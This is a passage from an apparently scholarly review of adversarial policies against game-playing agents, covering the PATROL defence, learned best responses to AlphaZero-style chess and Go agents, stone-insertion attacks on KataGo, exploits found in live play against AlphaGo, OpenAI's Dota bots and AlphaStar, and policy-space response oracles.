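Guo and colleagues present a proof that PATROL converges to an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as the number of training episodes grows. They describe this as a guarantee against any adversarial policy, but the result is about training that continues indefinitely and doesn't give a worst-case win rate for an agent trained for a fixed number of steps.

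One of their own test games also raises doubts about the guarantee. Player 1 chooses $x$ to make

$$f(x,y) = x^3 - 9x^2 - 2y^2x^3$$

as small as possible, and player 2 chooses $y$ to make it as large as possible, with both numbers between −50 and 50. Guo and colleagues give $(6, 0)$ as the only equilibrium and report that PATROL finds it. At $y = 0$, however, player 1 gets $f = -108$ by choosing 6 and $f = -147{,}500$ by choosing −50. The point $(6,0)$ is therefore only a local equilibrium. Unless the paper misprints the range, PATROL stopped in the kind of place where adversarial policies succeed.

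The experiments are more informative, because Guo and colleagues trained new adversaries against the finished agents. They used the original attack and the one by Wu and colleagues in the four robot games, Pong and StarCraft II, repeating each set-up four times. The adversaries beat ordinary self-play agents more often than those agents' training opponents did, but in every game they beat PATROL agents less often, on average, than the PATROL agents' training opponents did. The adversaries facing PATROL agents also stopped behaving strangely. In Sumo Ants, where these attacks rarely work, PATROL and self-play gave similar results. Guo and colleagues report that PATROL also resisted their own attack from 2021.

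PATROL agents also did well in ordinary play, beating self-play agents in about three quarters of StarCraft II games. PATROL needs more computing, since several policies have to train for each side. Choosing tougher opponents does not seem to be enough, because agents trained by self-play against the strongest earlier version also failed to withstand the attacks.

PATROL held up under renewed attack in its developers' tests, unlike the runners that Gleave and colleagues had fine-tuned, but the attacks were weak. An attacker could always use the opponent that the agent had trained with, so a best response must do at least as well as that opponent, and the new adversaries did worse. In one role of You Shall Not Pass, the existing opponent already won 76% of games, so an adversary could win 70% and still count as a failed attack. The same attacks did exploit PATROL agents less than self-play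 agents, which is evidence that PATROL agents are harder to exploit with these methods, but not a guarantee against every adversary.

### How to test a defence

A fair test of a defence should train a new adversary against the finished victim, and the attack must be strong enough for its failure to be evidence of robustness. One check is that the new adversary does at least as well as every known opponent. Starting some training runs from the strongest known opponent makes this likely, but other runs should start from random weights. Gleave and colleagues expect a randomly initialised adversary to succeed even against a victim at a local equilibrium, because it probably starts outside the region from which training leads back to that equilibrium.

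The number of training runs also matters, since an attacker can keep the best adversary and discard the rest. If each run has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious weakness, four runs will all miss it with probability $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. Even if one succeeds, the average win rate over the four may still be low. Averages are useful for comparing training methods, but to test worst-case behaviour, evaluators should report the best adversary and the number of attempts. They should then measure that adversary's win rate on new games, because the highest of several scores tends to be an overestimate.

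Testers should also use different kinds of attack. The StarCraft agent that held one adversary to a 13% win rate lost 96% of its games to another, so a tester who used only the original attack would have judged it fairly safe. The training budget also matters, because if the adversary's win rate is still rising when training ends, the final figure mainly reflects when the tester stopped.

Testers also need to measure ordinary play. Otherwise a developer could report the retrained runner's 95% success against its adversary without noticing that it had become nearly useless against a normal blocker. Watching how a new adversary wins helps to explain the result, and masking or blinding the victim can show whether the adversary confuses it or physically interferes with it. A change from one method to the other may improve understanding of the victim's weaknesses, but the victim is no safer if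 the adversary still wins as often.

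## Learned best responses to AlphaZero-style agents in chess and Go

The simulated robots were not especially good at their games, so a much stronger agent might have had no weaknesses to exploit. Researchers at DeepMind tested this by training opponents against their own versions of AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues published the work as a preprint in 2020 and, with different victims and results, as a conference paper in 2022. Their method, called approximate best response (ABR) in the preprint and ISMCTS-BR in the paper, is nearly the same in both.

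In the preprint, the adversary beat a Go agent at every search budget tested by exploiting how computers score the finished board. It beat a chess agent only early in that agent's training. The conference paper covers two other Go agents and no trained chess agent.

### How the algorithm works

Approximate best response (ABR) keeps AlphaZero's network, search and training loop, but the learner plays against a frozen victim instead of itself. The learner's search uses the victim's policy to predict its replies.

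In a game with hidden information, the adversary uses the victim's actions to form a belief about the victim's hidden cards, as local best response does in poker. It then samples one hand from this belief for each simulation.

In an example hand of Leduc poker, a toy game with two jacks, two queens and two kings, the adversary holds a queen and the victim has just raised. The victim always raises with a king, half the time with a queen and never with a jack. The two unseen kings therefore get a total weight of 2, the other queen gets 0.5 and the jacks get 0, so the adversary's simulations give the victim a king 80% of the time. A search that ignored the raise would give it a jack 40% of the time. Timbers and colleagues note that earlier searches of this type did not sample from the correct belief and therefore did not converge to a best response. Chess and Go have no hidden information to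 sample, so the adversary skips this step in those games.

Next, the simulation follows a path down the tree of continuations. On its own turns, the adversary picks moves by AlphaZero's rule, which adds an exploration bonus to each move's average value. On the victim's turns, it takes a move from the victim's policy. When the simulation reaches a new position, the adversary evaluates it with its own network, or uses the actual result if the game is over. It then updates the averages along the path and starts the next simulation.

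With enough simulations, the value of a position $s$ approaches

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a V(sa) & \text{if the adversary is to move,} \\ \sum_a \pi_\nu(a \mid s)\, V(sa) & \text{if the victim is to move,} \end{cases}$$

where $sa$ is the position after action $a$. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it takes a minimum on the opponent's turns. Suppose one move leads to an even game, worth 0.5, and another loses to a single correct reply but wins against everything else. If the victim finds the correct reply 30% of the time, an ordinary search values the second move at 0, while ABR values it at 0.7 and plays it.

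The network then trains on the finished games with the same kind of loss as AlphaZero. Because every game is against the same victim, the value estimate comes to predict the chance of beating that victim.

In chess and Go, the victim chooses its real moves by search, but the adversary predicts them from the victim's policy network alone. Wang and colleagues, who use a similar method against KataGo, point out that simulating the victim's full search would multiply the computation by the victim's search budget. If both sides used 800 simulations, a single move by the adversary could take hundreds of thousands of network evaluations. Leaving out the victim's search makes the victim look weaker than it is, so the adversary may set a trap that works against the network but fails against the search. It can learn this only from losses in real games.

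Wrong predictions make the adversary weaker, but its average result against the real victim still gives a lower bound on exploitability. An attacker without access to the victim's probabilities could therefore estimate them by querying the victim repeatedly, or train a network to imitate it.

### Tests with known answers

In the preprint, Timbers and colleagues first tried ABR on Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a small bluffing game. A computer can calculate the exact best response in both games. Against a player that acts randomly, a version of ABR that stored its estimates in a table found over 97% of the true exploitability in both games. The neural-network version found 94% in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc poker.

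They also trained agents for 100,000 episodes with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. These agents were slightly more exploitable than the random player in both games, and ABR found 93% of their exploitability in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice. However, a near-equilibrium opponent won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from the Leduc agent. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, a match against an equilibrium strategy can fail to reveal most of an agent's exploitability.

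In the conference paper, Timbers and colleagues tested more games and more victims. The games included Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive. Some victims came from CFR+, a fast version of counterfactual regret minimisation, which the researchers stopped after ten iterations so that the players were good but still exploitable.

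| Victim | Game | Share of the exact best response found |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | Leduc poker | 98% |
| Random player | Limit hold'em | 90% |
| Always calls | Limit hold'em | 97% |
| Always raises | Limit hold'em | 89% |
| CFR+ after ten rounds | Three sizes of Goofspiel | 96–100% |
| CFR+ after ten rounds | Four small Scotland Yard maps | 95–100% |

The 97% result against the player that always calls clearly improves on the preprint's 69%. These tests show that the program works as intended, but they can't show how close the method comes to a best response in Go, because the victims were either very simple or played small games.

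One experiment in Leduc poker tried measuring how hard a weakness is to find. A player that always folds has an exact exploitability of 1, and a CFR+ player stopped after seven iterations has 1.01. Although these values are nearly equal, the adversary needed more training to exploit the CFR+ player.

### A strong poker program

Slumbot, the no-limit hold'em program that local best response had already beaten, was a harder test. Timbers and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 version as closely as they could, using data files from its developer, Eric Jackson. The adversary could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all-in, and it won 1,259 mbb a hand, more than the 750 Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand.

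This was also more than local best response had won from Slumbot when it could bet in every round, at most 763 mbb. But when local best response had to wait until the third round to bet, it won 4,020 mbb with the same four actions. Timbers and colleagues attribute this result to hand-tuning for poker, which their own method does not need.

That is a good reason to prefer ISMCTS-BR as a general tool, but only the largest loss matters for measuring Slumbot's exploitability. ISMCTS-BR could also have waited until the third round, but it didn't learn to. If the rebuilt program plays like the original, ISMCTS-BR found less than a third of the loss that a hand-written rule had already exposed.

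### The chess agent

For the 2020 preprint, Timbers and colleagues trained a chess agent with AlphaZero's method and attacked copies saved at different stages of training. They measured training in minibatches, each a group of 2,048 positions from which the network learns in one update. ABR learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 minibatches, but none of the copies saved after 100,000 or more. Additional runs gave similar results. The agent's full training lasted 400,000 minibatches according to the preprint's main text, but 550,000 according to its appendix.

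The agent was weak even with search. Given a tenth of a second per move, it could beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, at level 5 but no higher, on a scale from 0 to 20. Its policy network alone could not beat level 0. The appendix describes the agent as roughly comparable to level 0, which probably refers to the network without search.

Stockfish at full strength would presumably beat the chess agent in nearly every game, so a winning opponent existed and ABR failed to find it. These results therefore do not show that more training made the agent robust. Timbers and colleagues think that ABR never won a game and so had nothing to learn from, the problem that Gleave had expected with the robots. They suggest starting the adversary's network from one that has already learned to predict the results of the victim's self-play games.

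ABR also had some trouble finishing chess games, drawing about 10% of them even against an opponent that moved at random. Because each run took a lot of compute, Timbers and colleagues did not tune the hyperparameters for the attacks on AlphaZero-style agents. Except when they had to fix bugs, they reported the first run in each setting. They therefore did not pick out their best results, but a more persistent attacker might have done better.

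### Dead stones in Go

The Go agent in the preprint was a much better player. After training on 350,000 minibatches of 4,096 positions, its policy network won every game against two older programs, GNU Go at level 10 and Pachi with 100,000 simulations per move. ABR still learned to beat the agent at every search budget tested, though it took longer to find an exploit when the agent used more simulations.

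The exploit depends on how a game of Go ends. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may pass instead, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring most Go programs use, each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that only their stones surround.

At the end of a Go game, the board often contains dead stones, which the opponent has not captured but their owner could not save if play continued. As Wang and colleagues describe, human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee. Most computer Go environments count every stone left on the board.

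Counting dead stones as alive can change the score a lot. Suppose White surrounds a region of 20 points that contains three dead black stones. If the players remove those stones, White gets 20 points for the region. If a computer counts them as alive, the 17 connected empty points touch stones of both colours and count for neither player. Black then gets three points and White gets none, which shifts the score by 23 points in Black's favour.

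ABR did not pass until the board was almost full. Then both sides passed, and ABR won on the computer's count. The victim's value estimate had shown a win for the victim until the end of the game, and a human referee would also have given the victim the win.

Timbers and colleagues examined how the victim's search went wrong. The policy network gave passing a very low probability, so the search didn't explore it until the very end of the game. The value network then rated passing at 1.0, a certain win, although it led to a loss. More search corrected the estimate, in one case to 0.23, but by then passing already had the most visits, so the victim still passed.

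An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the victim runs 800 simulations. The first 100 that explore passing return a value of 1, and later ones reach the loss and return 0. After 435 visits, the average value of passing is $100/435 \approx 0.23$. Suppose the alternatives looked even worse until that point, and the search now stops exploring passing. The other moves share the remaining 365 visits, so passing still has the most. The victim passes because it chooses the move with the most visits, even though most of those visits came before the estimated value of passing fell below that of an alternative.

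Timbers and colleagues guess that the value network was wrong because it had seen boards like this only at the very start of training and had since forgotten that they lead to a loss. Later copies of the agent presumably no longer reached such positions, so self-play did not correct the network's evaluation of them. The network then made the same mistake in many related positions, so averaging over a search tree could not cancel the error.

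### Whether a scoring exploit counts

Timbers and colleagues compare the final boards to a noise image that a classifier labels as a dog, as opposed to a picture of a dog that it labels as a car. In other words, the adversary led the victim to a strange board rather than making it misjudge an ordinary one.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) raise a stronger objection. They argue that players normally capture or remove dead stones before using this kind of count, so the adversary still loses by any realistic judgment. They were writing about the first adversary to beat KataGo, but their point applies equally to ABR because both adversaries won by getting the victim to pass too early. A programmer could also block the exploit with a simple rule making the agent capture all dead stones before it passes.

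However, the computer's count determined the reward in the game the victim had learned to play. The adversary made only legal moves, and the victim lost by the standard its training was supposed to optimise. The explanation about forgetting also requires that self-play used the same count, since otherwise the victim could never have learned that these boards were losses.

ABR's exploit is good evidence that self-play can leave a strong agent with a serious error under the rules it plays by, and that extra search may not fix the error. But it is poor evidence that the agent misunderstands the parts of Go that human players care about, such as which groups can survive. A Go player who heard only that ABR had beaten the agent at every search budget would probably get the wrong idea of how the agent lost.

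### Two Go agents with different weaknesses

In the 2022 paper, Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go agents whose value networks were trained on different targets. AlphaZero MSE's network learned to predict the final result of each game, as in the original AlphaZero. AlphaZero TD25's network was trained with a 25-step temporal-difference target, meaning it learned to match its own estimate 25 moves later. Both victims used 800 simulations per move.

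| Victim | Games won by the other agent | Games won by ISMCTS-BR |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero MSE | 76.75% | about 20% |
| AlphaZero TD25 | 23.25% | about 40% |

TD25 was 207 Elo points stronger than MSE in direct play but lost twice as many games to the adversary. Timbers and colleagues conclude that MSE was less exploitable. They warn that a developer who compared the agents only in direct matches would have chosen TD25 without noticing that it performed worse under attack.

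The warning is sensible, but the figures don't show which agent is more exploitable. ISMCTS-BR won less than half its games against each agent, so its results give no useful lower bound on exploitability. In the table, TD25 did best against MSE, and its score of 76.75% shows that MSE's exploitability is at least 0.27 on a scale where a win is worth 1. Neither opponent in the table gives a useful bound for TD25, so by these bounds alone, MSE has the larger proven weakness.

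The experiment shows that one learning method, with the same amount of training, made more progress against the stronger agent. Each result is an average over the last five network updates in a run, so it doesn't show how much a second run might have differed. ISMCTS-BR also did much worse against MSE than TD25 did, so its training had stopped far short of a best response.

### A curriculum of rising search budgets

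Timbers and colleagues then made the task easier to learn. They trained the adversary against a victim that used one simulation per move, and so played almost directly from its network. Once the adversary had learned to win, they continued training it against the same kind of victim with 10 simulations per move, then 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. This kind of curriculum addresses the problem that had probably stopped the chess attack, because the adversary gets some early wins to learn from and can adapt its play as the victim improves.

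The curriculum greatly raised the adversary's win rate, but accounts differ on how much. The text of the 2022 paper reports a win rate of around 90% without giving the victim's search budget. Wang and colleagues read the paper's graph as showing 90% against a victim without search and 65% against one with 800 simulations. The two accounts are compatible if the 90% in the text refers to the early part of the curriculum.

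For any claim about agents that search, it matters whether the adversary's win rate is 90% or 65%. A 90% win rate would prove an exploitability of at least 0.4, while 65% proves only that it is at least 0.15. For the full budget of 800, 65% is the safer figure to use. It is still a clear success for the adversary, although TD25 wins a larger share of its games against MSE without having trained to beat it.

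The curriculum also casts doubt on the earlier comparison between the two agents. If a better training schedule can raise the win rate from 20–40% to at least 65%, the original gap may reflect how quickly the adversary began learning more than how exploitable each agent was.

The conference paper doesn't describe how the adversary won, so it is unclear whether the adversary left dead stones on the board, as ABR had done. The paper also reports no games against ordinary players, which would show whether the adversary was good at Go in general or weak against opponents other than its victim. General skill seems less likely, because the adversaries in the main experiments trained for 100,000 steps, compared with 800,000 in AlphaZero's standard training. Still, without those games, the paper gives weaker evidence of non-transitivity than the robot experiments, where weak opponents beat the victims.

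### The strength of the Go victim

DeepMind never published games between the 2022 victim and human players, and outsiders cannot run it, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. They identified it as a replica of AlphaZero trained for the full 800,000 steps, and they quoted a message in which Timbers and colleagues said that internal tests matched the original training runs.

The estimates add the victim's lead over other programs to those programs' strength relative to humans, which is roughly known. The ratings are on the scale of goratings.org, a website that ranks professional players. The top human was rated 3,845 at the time.

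| Reference program | Victim's lead in Elo points | Victim's estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 1,868 | 3,813 |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 1,230 | 3,419 |
| GNU Go, level 10 | 2,099 | 3,174 |

These ratings range from just below the world's best human player to about 300th place. Another estimate, based on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, puts the victim slightly above Lee. This estimate is doubtful because it compares programs that compute for about a second with a man who had two hours to think.

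The leads over the reference programs are too large to measure precisely. A gap of 1,868 Elo points means that Pachi should win about one game in 47,000, so nobody could check it by direct play. Each estimate also assumes that strength is transitive across very different programs, which is doubtful because the adversaries in this study break that assumption. Wang and colleagues rate the victim in one place as at least as good as a top-200 professional, and in another as somewhere between the top 300 and slightly superhuman.

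The 2022 victim played its game far better than the simulated robots played theirs, probably at a professional level. But the result did not settle whether an adversary could beat a clearly superhuman agent. Wang and colleagues cite this as a main difference from their own work, whose victim could examine up to ten million positions per move.

### Computing cost

These attacks need far more computing than an attack on a simulated robot, which took eight hours on four processor cores. In 2020, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's TPU chips for one day, 64 to play games and four to train the network. In 2022, each experiment used about 128 newer chips to play games and four to train the network.

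ABR is not worth using in small games. In Leduc poker, it takes 150 seconds to find an approximate best response, five million times as long as the 30 microseconds needed to compute an exact one. Its advantage is that it still works in games like Go, where the exact calculation is impossible.

The cost also discourages second attempts. The preprint's chess agents, for example, never faced an adversary that had trained with a curriculum.

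### Adding moves to Go positions

Lan and colleagues attacked Go programs without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should not matter, and checked whether the program then made an obvious mistake.

Every extra stone on a Go board is visible, so it is difficult to define one that doesn't matter. Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 simulations as an examiner, and called a move meaningless if it changed KataGo's estimated chance of winning by at most 0.1 compared with passing. They also restricted the added stones to areas that one player already controlled.

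In the one-move attack, one player adds a stone and the other passes. In the two-move attack, each player adds a stone. The same player is to move as before in both cases. An attack on the program's choice of move succeeds if the program chose a good move in the original position but, after the change, chooses one that lowers the chance of winning by at least 0.5. The original move must still be good after the change, so that a human can compare the two moves.

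A typical game offers about 600,000 altered positions, and it would take too long for the examiner to search them all. For attacks on the program's value estimate, Lan and colleagues used a short calculation to discard most of them. Write $V$ for the examiner's estimate, $v$ for the estimate of the program under attack, $s$ for the original position and $s'$ for the altered one. A successful attack needs $|v(s') - V(s')| \ge 0.5$ and $|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1$, and therefore

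$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4.$$

The examiner has already evaluated $s$, so the attacker can check this condition by running only the program under attack on $s'$. The check eliminated more than 99% of the altered positions. Lan and colleagues also worked backwards from the end of each game, because a move that matters late in the game usually mattered earlier too. Together these shortcuts usually made the search over a hundred times faster.

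They tested KataGo at several search budgets on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. They counted an attack on a game as a success if it worked on at least one position. The table shows how often the attack made KataGo choose a losing move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | One added move | Up to two added moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
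| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

With only 19 games, the differences between the first few rows could easily be chance, but the drop at 50 simulations is substantial. In one example, KataGo should capture a large white group, and it did so in the original position. With two irrelevant stones added elsewhere, it rescued four of its own stones instead. Its network now gave the capture such a low probability that 50 simulations were not enough to discover how good it was.

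Lan and colleagues say that strong Go agents are superhuman with 50 simulations. Wang and colleagues rank KataGo with eight simulations among the world's top 500 players and consider it superhuman with more than 128. The attack therefore targeted a very strong player, but not a clearly superhuman one.

Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and needed longer to confirm the rest. They could recognise all the program's new moves as losing mistakes when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search, because those mistakes were subtler.

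Lan and colleagues also compared the networks of four Go programs and found that stronger programs were not always more robust. KataGo, the strongest of the four, was the hardest to trick into a bad move. But its value estimates were easier to distort than those of Leela Zero, an older program that KataGo beats in more than 99% of games.

The main objection, made by Wang and colleagues, is that the network sees an unrealistic move history. Lan and colleagues provide some support for this objection, having found that many attacks succeeded because the programs relied too heavily on the last move. In the example with the white group, KataGo's network found the capture even without search when the record showed a different last move.

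They then averaged the network's move probabilities over the original record and a version that listed the same moves in a different order. Without search, the success rate fell from 84% to 58% for one added move and from 100% to 89% for two. The misleading history therefore explains some of the failures, and possibly more than these figures suggest, since the original order still supplied half of each average.

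An unrealistic position can still show that a network generalises badly, and people have no trouble with the same board. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not lead a program into the positions they found, as an adversarial policy would have to. They suggest training an opponent to do this. In late 2022 they still considered the problem open, because the first adversary to beat KataGo would have lost under human scoring.

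## Exploits found in live play and during training

Human players had found weaknesses in several strong game-playing agents before anyone trained an adversary against a Go program, sometimes on stage and within a handful of games. These wins show that an opponent can exploit an agent's weaknesses in real play. They are much weaker evidence of how often an exploit works or what causes it, because hardly anyone repeated the games under controlled conditions.

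### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol had already lost three games to AlphaGo when he won the fourth on 13 March 2016. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), wrote that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, but that Lee then played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. AlphaGo's value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the estimate dropped steeply only at move 87, according to remarks by Hassabis in NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016).

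DeepMind's researchers called errors of this kind delusions. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said in a 2020 episode of Lex Fridman's podcast (*#86*) that before the match his team had seen them in about one game in five, and that a delusion could last for tens of moves. He therefore predicted a 4–1 result. At that rate, the probability of at least one delusion in five games is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$. An opponent who knew how to cause delusions could presumably make them much more frequent.

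Lee doesn't seem to have had a repeatable method. In game three he started a complicated ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing and recapturing. Silver said that earlier Go programs had never coped with the kind of ko Lee set up, but AlphaGo handled it perfectly. After game four, according to DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*, Lee said that AlphaGo had more trouble playing Black and responded badly to an unexpected move. He then chose Black for game five, which left AlphaGo with White, and lost.

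That last game also showed that a delusion is hard to recognise from outside. AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, which looked like another blunder. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version, checked the program's records. He reports in *Challenge Match* that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed and that, unlike in game four, it was not confused. Silver recalled that his team remained convinced until the last few moves that AlphaGo was misjudging the position.

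DeepMind never published a firm explanation of the mistake at move 79. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's programmers, offered two possibilities in a talk in June 2016, according to notes in a forum thread by wineandgolover, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. The right answer may have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. A longer search helps with the first problem but may not help with the second. Huang said that the latest version found the correct reply. Someone in the audience asked how many similar weaknesses remained, which a test on one position cannot answer.

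On the day of the loss, Silver had said that it was hard to predict where a self-taught program would have holes in its knowledge, and hard to find them by internal evaluation alone, according to the news site beSUCCESS. DeepMind responded mainly with more and better training. By May 2017, a version called AlphaGo Master had learned from its predecessors' self-play games, Okun reported from a Go summit in China. It could give the version that played Lee a three-stone head start and had gone 60 games unbeaten against top professionals.

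Silver's team had also collected 100 positions that earlier versions misjudged. Silver said in an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers* that AlphaZero eventually judged all of them correctly, without training aimed at them. When his team restarted training from new random weights, it corrected the same errors in roughly the same order.

This is good evidence that self-play can repair serious errors. But the 100 positions came from AlphaGo's mistakes, so they were a poor test for new mistakes that AlphaZero might make. Timbers and colleagues later found such a mistake in their AlphaZero-style Go agent, which passed too early and lost under the computer's scoring.

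In his conversation with Fridman, Silver accepted that correcting one error can create another. He argued that self-improvement would still lead to optimal play if the program could represent every position separately, as in a huge table. As a test, he predicted that an AlphaZero with far more computing power would beat the existing one by 100 games to nil, and that a later version would beat that one by the same score. That result would show a large gain in head-to-head strength, but not that the new program was hard to exploit.

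### OpenAI's Dota 2 bots

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight past each other's towers to reach the enemy base. Each player controls a "hero", and both sides are helped by waves of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. In the one-on-one version, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot that had learned this version by self-play, without search, and had beaten the world's top professionals.

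Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave a more candid account of the bot's results. The bot had beaten the top player Arteezy 10–0, the one-on-one specialist Sumail 6–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0, but earlier that week the professional Pajkatt had won one of three games against it. He bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, much earlier than usual. He then lured the bot into a fight it would normally have won and used the wand to heal himself.

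The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never trained against an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI's researchers had limited training to a few dozen approved sets of items, none of which included an early wand. They added a set with the wand to the list and continued training. The cause is unusually clear for a case from live play because the developers knew what they had left out.

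Self-play also uncovered a weakness by itself that week. A new version kept losing a lot of health at the start of each game, and the researchers considered going back to an older one. They then noticed that the bot was baiting its training opponents, copies of itself, into attacking too aggressively. Further self-play taught the bot to counter the trick. Self-play could not have revealed the early wand, because no copy of the bot was allowed to buy one.

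OpenAI then set up the bot at a public event, where players tried to beat it by any means over more than 1,000 games. Three kinds of attack succeeded:

- A player could repeatedly attract the bot's creeps as they appeared and lead dozens of them around the map, until the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Two cheap items gave the player a speed advantage and an early kill, which the player then had to turn into a second.
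- Several very skilled players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five hits with one spell in quick succession.

Leading creeps around the map looks most like an adversarial policy, since the player hardly fights. The spell attack is closer to outplaying the bot, because few people have the skill for it. OpenAI gave no success rate for any of the three exploits, so we can't tell from the 1,000 games whether a player who knew one could win reliably. Its researchers thought they could fix all three the same way they had fixed the early wand exploit, but wrote that the five-a-side game would need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

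In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, in two straight games that used a pool of 17 heroes instead of the full selection. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, pointed out that OG had slipped to about 11th in one ranking by then, but also that OpenAI Five had privately beaten three other professional teams 2–0. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known its earlier one-on-one bot was exploitable but did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. To find out, it let anyone play against OpenAI Five for four days.

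Christopher Berner and colleagues at OpenAI reported the results later that year in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. It lost the other 42 to 29 of the 3,193 teams that took part.

This is the only one of these live tests with a large, known number of games, and it is evidence that ordinary players could not easily find a working exploit. But the bot's 99.4% win rate is an average over all players, whereas exploitability depends on the best opponent. A team that won ten games out of ten with a reliable exploit would have lowered the win rate by only 0.14 percentage points. Teams also had only four days to practise. OpenAI had already decided to retire the bot from competition, so the public never got to attack a repaired version.

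### AlphaStar's loss to MaNa

DeepMind announced its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, in January 2019. StarCraft II is a game of hidden information in which players build bases and armies and fight in real time. AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in private matches. They played a different agent in each game, so neither could use what he had learned about one agent in the next game.

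MaNa then beat a new version of AlphaStar in a live exhibition game. He repeatedly flew units into its base in a transport and lifted them out whenever its army returned to defend. This gave him time to build the force that won the game. A human opponent would probably have left a few suitable units in the base.

This new version had to move a camera around the map as a person does, while the earlier agents could see every visible part of the map at once. DeepMind called it a prototype that had trained for only seven days, and hoped to test a fully trained one later. In DeepMind's own ratings, the camera version was almost as strong as its predecessors, so the interface alone may not explain the loss. We can't tell from one game how much the interface, the short training and MaNa's tactic each contributed, or how often the tactic would have worked.

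### Known weaknesses of Go programs

Go players and programmers had more time than these professionals, because they could run public programs at home. Wang and colleagues list the failures they knew of, drawing largely on conversations with David Wu, the creator of KataGo.

The best known exploit involves ladders, often the first tactic a beginner learns. One player extends a chain of stones diagonally across the board to avoid capture while the other chases it, and each has only one workable move per turn. The chain escapes only if it meets friendly stones. If it reaches the edge or enemy stones first, the chaser captures all of it. A program has to look dozens of moves ahead to work out the result, which a person can find by tracing the diagonal by eye.

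Tree search spreads its simulations over many moves, so reading a long forced line takes many simulations. If 90% of the simulations follow the correct continuation at each step, only $0.9^{40} \approx 1.5\%$ are still on the line after 40 moves, or about 12 out of 800. Wang and colleagues report that programs misread ladders even with thousands of simulations per move, although the problem is worst early in training and with little search.

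Wu solved this in KataGo by writing separate code that works out ladders and gives the result to the network as an extra input. Programs also occasionally missed a chance to capture a very large group on the next move, which an intermediate player would have seen. Wu therefore gave KataGo's network direct counts of each group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones. For some extremely complicated openings, where one side must find unusual moves, he added a large collection of variations to the training games. Other programs still played some of these openings badly.

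Mirror Go is the closest of these to a crude adversarial policy. The player copies each of the program's moves on the opposite side of the board. This sometimes wins, but over a long game even a program that hasn't been prepared for it will usually come across a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

The list also includes groups of stones that form a closed loop. Wu hypothesizes that information travels around the loop inside the network, which cannot detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the group's safety. Such loops are rare in normal play, and nobody knew that an opponent could exploit them consistently.

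Wu's repairs worked because he could describe each flaw. A targeted repair, such as an extra input for ladders, doesn't fix a weakness nobody has noticed. The list also contains only failures that were common or striking enough for someone to recognise.

### Policy-space response oracles

Developers had meanwhile begun to build the search for weaknesses into training. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind published *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, or an approximation to one. Each side keeps a growing set of policies, and training repeats four steps:

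1. Every policy on one side plays every policy on the other, and the average results go into a table.
2. A solver uses the table to give each policy a probability, which produces a mixture for each side.
3. Each side trains a new policy against the other side's mixture, which stays fixed in the meantime.
4. The new policies join their sets.

In the third step, the learner faces the same one-player problem as an attacker with a frozen victim, except that the victim is a mixture of policies. The resulting exploit reveals a failure and also becomes part of later training.

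Rock-paper-scissors shows why keeping old policies matters. If both sides start with rock, the best response is paper. Paper wins in the table for rock and paper, so the solver gives it all the weight, and the next best response is scissors. Once all three are in the table, the solver gives each a third of the weight. No new policy can beat that mixture on average, so training stops at the equilibrium instead of cycling forever.

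Several older methods are special cases that depend on the choice of solver. If the solver puts all the weight on the latest policy, each learner trains only against its newest opponent, much as in simple self-play. If it weights all policies equally, the result is a form of fictitious play. If it computes an equilibrium of the table, the result is the double oracle algorithm, which reaches an equilibrium of the full game when every best response is exact. Learned best responses are only approximate, so the policies may still be exploitable even after the set stops growing.

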